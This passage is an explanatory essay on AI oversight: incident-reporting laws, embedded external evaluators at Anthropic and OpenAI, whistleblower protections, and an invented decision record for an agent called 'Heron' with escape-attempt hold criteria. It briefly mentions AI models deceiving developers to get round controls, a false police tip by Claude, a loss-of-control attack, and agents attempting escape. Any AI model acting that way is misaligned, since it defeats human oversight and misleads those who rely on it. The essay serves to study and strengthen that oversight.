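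The law also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) points out that the threshold is high. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased, so it is unclear whether a break-in that injures nobody has to be reported. Because the deadline runs from discovery, it doesn't speed up the reporting of incidents that a developer is slow to notice, such as Claude's false tip to the police.

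A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The best scored 34% and the median was 18%, though some companies have since revised their frameworks, so these scores are out of date. Many of the companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and it is hard to violate a commitment that vague.

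The state can also sue. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. No court has tested these allegations yet, but a lawsuit may bring out internal documents that no reporting rule covers, as the Vioxx cases did.

The European Union's AI Act applies to more models than California's law. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the Act's threshold as 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Those who sign must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time they release the model.

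If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the code lets the developer submit an interim report first and the full report up to 15 working days later. A model could be in public use for three weeks before the regulator sees all the evidence. The code also sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on the harm. The public sees less of the evidence than the regulator, because developers need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk.

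Illinois will require audits from 2028, so these audits can't yet provide evidence about current models. Their value will depend on whether auditors can see the raw records and on who chooses the auditor.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testers want this access. Outside testers used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face attack began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, which testers can't learn from the model alone.

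Anthropic began giving METR this kind of access in October. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. OpenAI announced four groups of evaluators in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary a great deal:

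| Evaluator | Works at | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | The company's risks and practices | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological part of one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
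| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, at first |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

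OpenAI's terms for evaluators fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised, according to researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the evaluators can read staff messages on Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may discourage employees from sharing bad news. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

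According to the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over inconvenient testimony. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement. This right is a safeguard against suppression because readers who know that something is missing can treat the report with suspicion.

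The evaluations at OpenAI are short as well. Apollo has six people there for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Thezvi points out that none of the four groups is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Both companies chose their evaluators, and neither appears to have given them the power to hold back a release.

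### Whistleblowers and safety cases for training

If evaluators look in the wrong place, an employee may be the only person who can redirect them. Japan's nuclear regulator learned of the fraud at Hamaoka this way. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage critical risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that the law defines "employees" more narrowly than an earlier California bill and sets a higher threshold for what they may disclose. A contractor who rates a model's answers and sees a problem could therefore have less protection than the engineer who built the model.

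Company policies add a small safeguard. When Transformer examined OpenAI's policy in late 2025, reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. OpenAI hadn't committed to publishing how many reports it received or what happened to them, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the reporting process worked.

In the most worrying recent case, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, apparently for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Thezvi doesn't claim to know whether the firings were justified, but thinks they may discourage others from speaking to evaluators. That could happen even if OpenAI had good reasons, since other employees can't easily check them.

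OpenAI's proposed safety cases for training runs might reveal problems earlier, because reviewers could question the argument for a run before anyone considers releasing the model. Transluce will receive some of the documents, so at least one outside group can compare OpenAI's argument with its tests. But OpenAI still writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough. Nobody knows yet whether safety cases will lead the company to stop a risky run or will only record its reasons for going ahead.

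### A decision record for an invented model

Several of these safeguards fit into one short document. Suppose a developer's committee meets on 12 June to decide whether to release an AI agent called Heron. It has the usual release report and this decision record:

| Entry | Heron |
|---|---|
| Hold criteria, fixed on 1 April | Five or more escape attempts in 40 long tasks, or more than two dangerous answers to 100 questions about pathogens |
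| Tests planned | Six |
| Test runs started, according to the computer log | Eight |
| Results reported | Five |
| Missing results | Pathogen test, due on 15 June; two runs of the shared-network test, no reason given |
| Escape attempts in long tasks | 7 of 40 |
| Version tested | Version 11 for the escape test, version 14 for the others; version 14 is the one for release |
| Dissents, written before the discussion | The head of network testing wants a hold until the escape test is repeated on version 14 |
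| Condition for reopening | Any late result that meets a hold criterion, or any escape in real use, suspends the release until the committee meets again |

The release report dilutes the escape result by averaging in the short tasks, which gives "under 4%". The record must state the result in the same terms as the hold criterion, so the committee sees seven attempts against a limit of four. The committee must then either hold Heron or openly waive a rule it made ten weeks earlier.

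The pathogen test shows how the record exposes delay. The test finishes three days after the meeting, so a report that covers only finished tests wouldn't mention it. Because the record gives the date, members can wait for the result. If they go ahead and the result is bad, the release stops without anyone having to persuade a busy executive to call another meeting.

The record also reveals suppressed results. The team ran the shared-network test three times, failed twice, and reported only the pass. The computer log counts the runs, so the committee knows that two results are missing. A broken server may have caused both failures, in which case the team can say so and show the evidence. If the team doesn't explain the missing results, the committee can treat its silence as bad news.

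The version entry also matters because the committee has no escape test to show that version 14 is safer than version 11, though it might be. Under the cautious rule, the team has to run one on version 14 before the release.

These safeguards would not catch a danger that nobody thought to test for, or a team that ran its tests on a computer the log didn't cover. A committee could also set its criteria too low, but outsiders could judge those criteria before the result was known, when it is harder to choose a limit that the model happens to meet. The public version could omit the dangerous details and still give the number of tests, the missing results and the dissents.

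### What these safeguards cost

Any hold criterion will sometimes stop a safe product. Suppose that dangerous agents try to escape in 20% of long tasks and acceptable ones in 5%, and that a developer tests 1,000 agents, of which 100 are dangerous. With 40 long tasks each, two possible criteria would do this:

| Hold if there are | Acceptable agents held, out of 900 | Dangerous agents released, out of 100 |
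|---|---|---|
| Five or more attempts | 43 | 8 |
| Three or more attempts | 291 | 1 |

The stricter rule stops about seven more dangerous agents and causes about 248 more unnecessary holds, or roughly 36 for each extra dangerous agent it stops. It is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous agent is more than about 36 times as bad as an unnecessary hold. That is probably true for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, but probably not for one that occasionally deletes a customer's files. Running more tests would reduce both kinds of mistake but would take time.

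Unnecessary holds can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its other reactors and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people then used less energy and that more of them died in very cold weather. Some of the reactors may have been dangerous, so this doesn't show that all of them should have kept running. But a committee that considers only the harm from releasing an AI model will overlook the harm from holding it, which could include keeping a useful tool from people defending hospital networks.

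A full public account of a pathogen test could help somebody make the pathogen, and a developer might train future models on published test questions, which would make the test useless. These risks justify restricting the details to a few evaluators, but the developer should still disclose that the test took place and whether the model failed it. A developer could also cite security to redact results that are only commercially embarrassing, so somebody outside the company should be able to read the redacted passages and object.

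The hardest objection to answer is that strict records may discourage people from writing things down, as worries about lawyers did at General Motors. If managers know that regulators or opposing lawyers will read every dissent, they may prefer to settle disagreements without recording them. SB 53 could similarly encourage developers to keep their frameworks vague, because they can be fined for breaking them.

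Automatic logs help because they don't depend on anyone's willingness to report bad news. Protecting the people who report it may help too. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. It removes their names, and the regulator generally doesn't penalise accidental violations that they report promptly. Crews have filed very many reports, which suggests that people will put bad news in writing if they won't lose their licence for it. A developer could treat honest dissents and test failures the same way, and penalise only people who leave them out.
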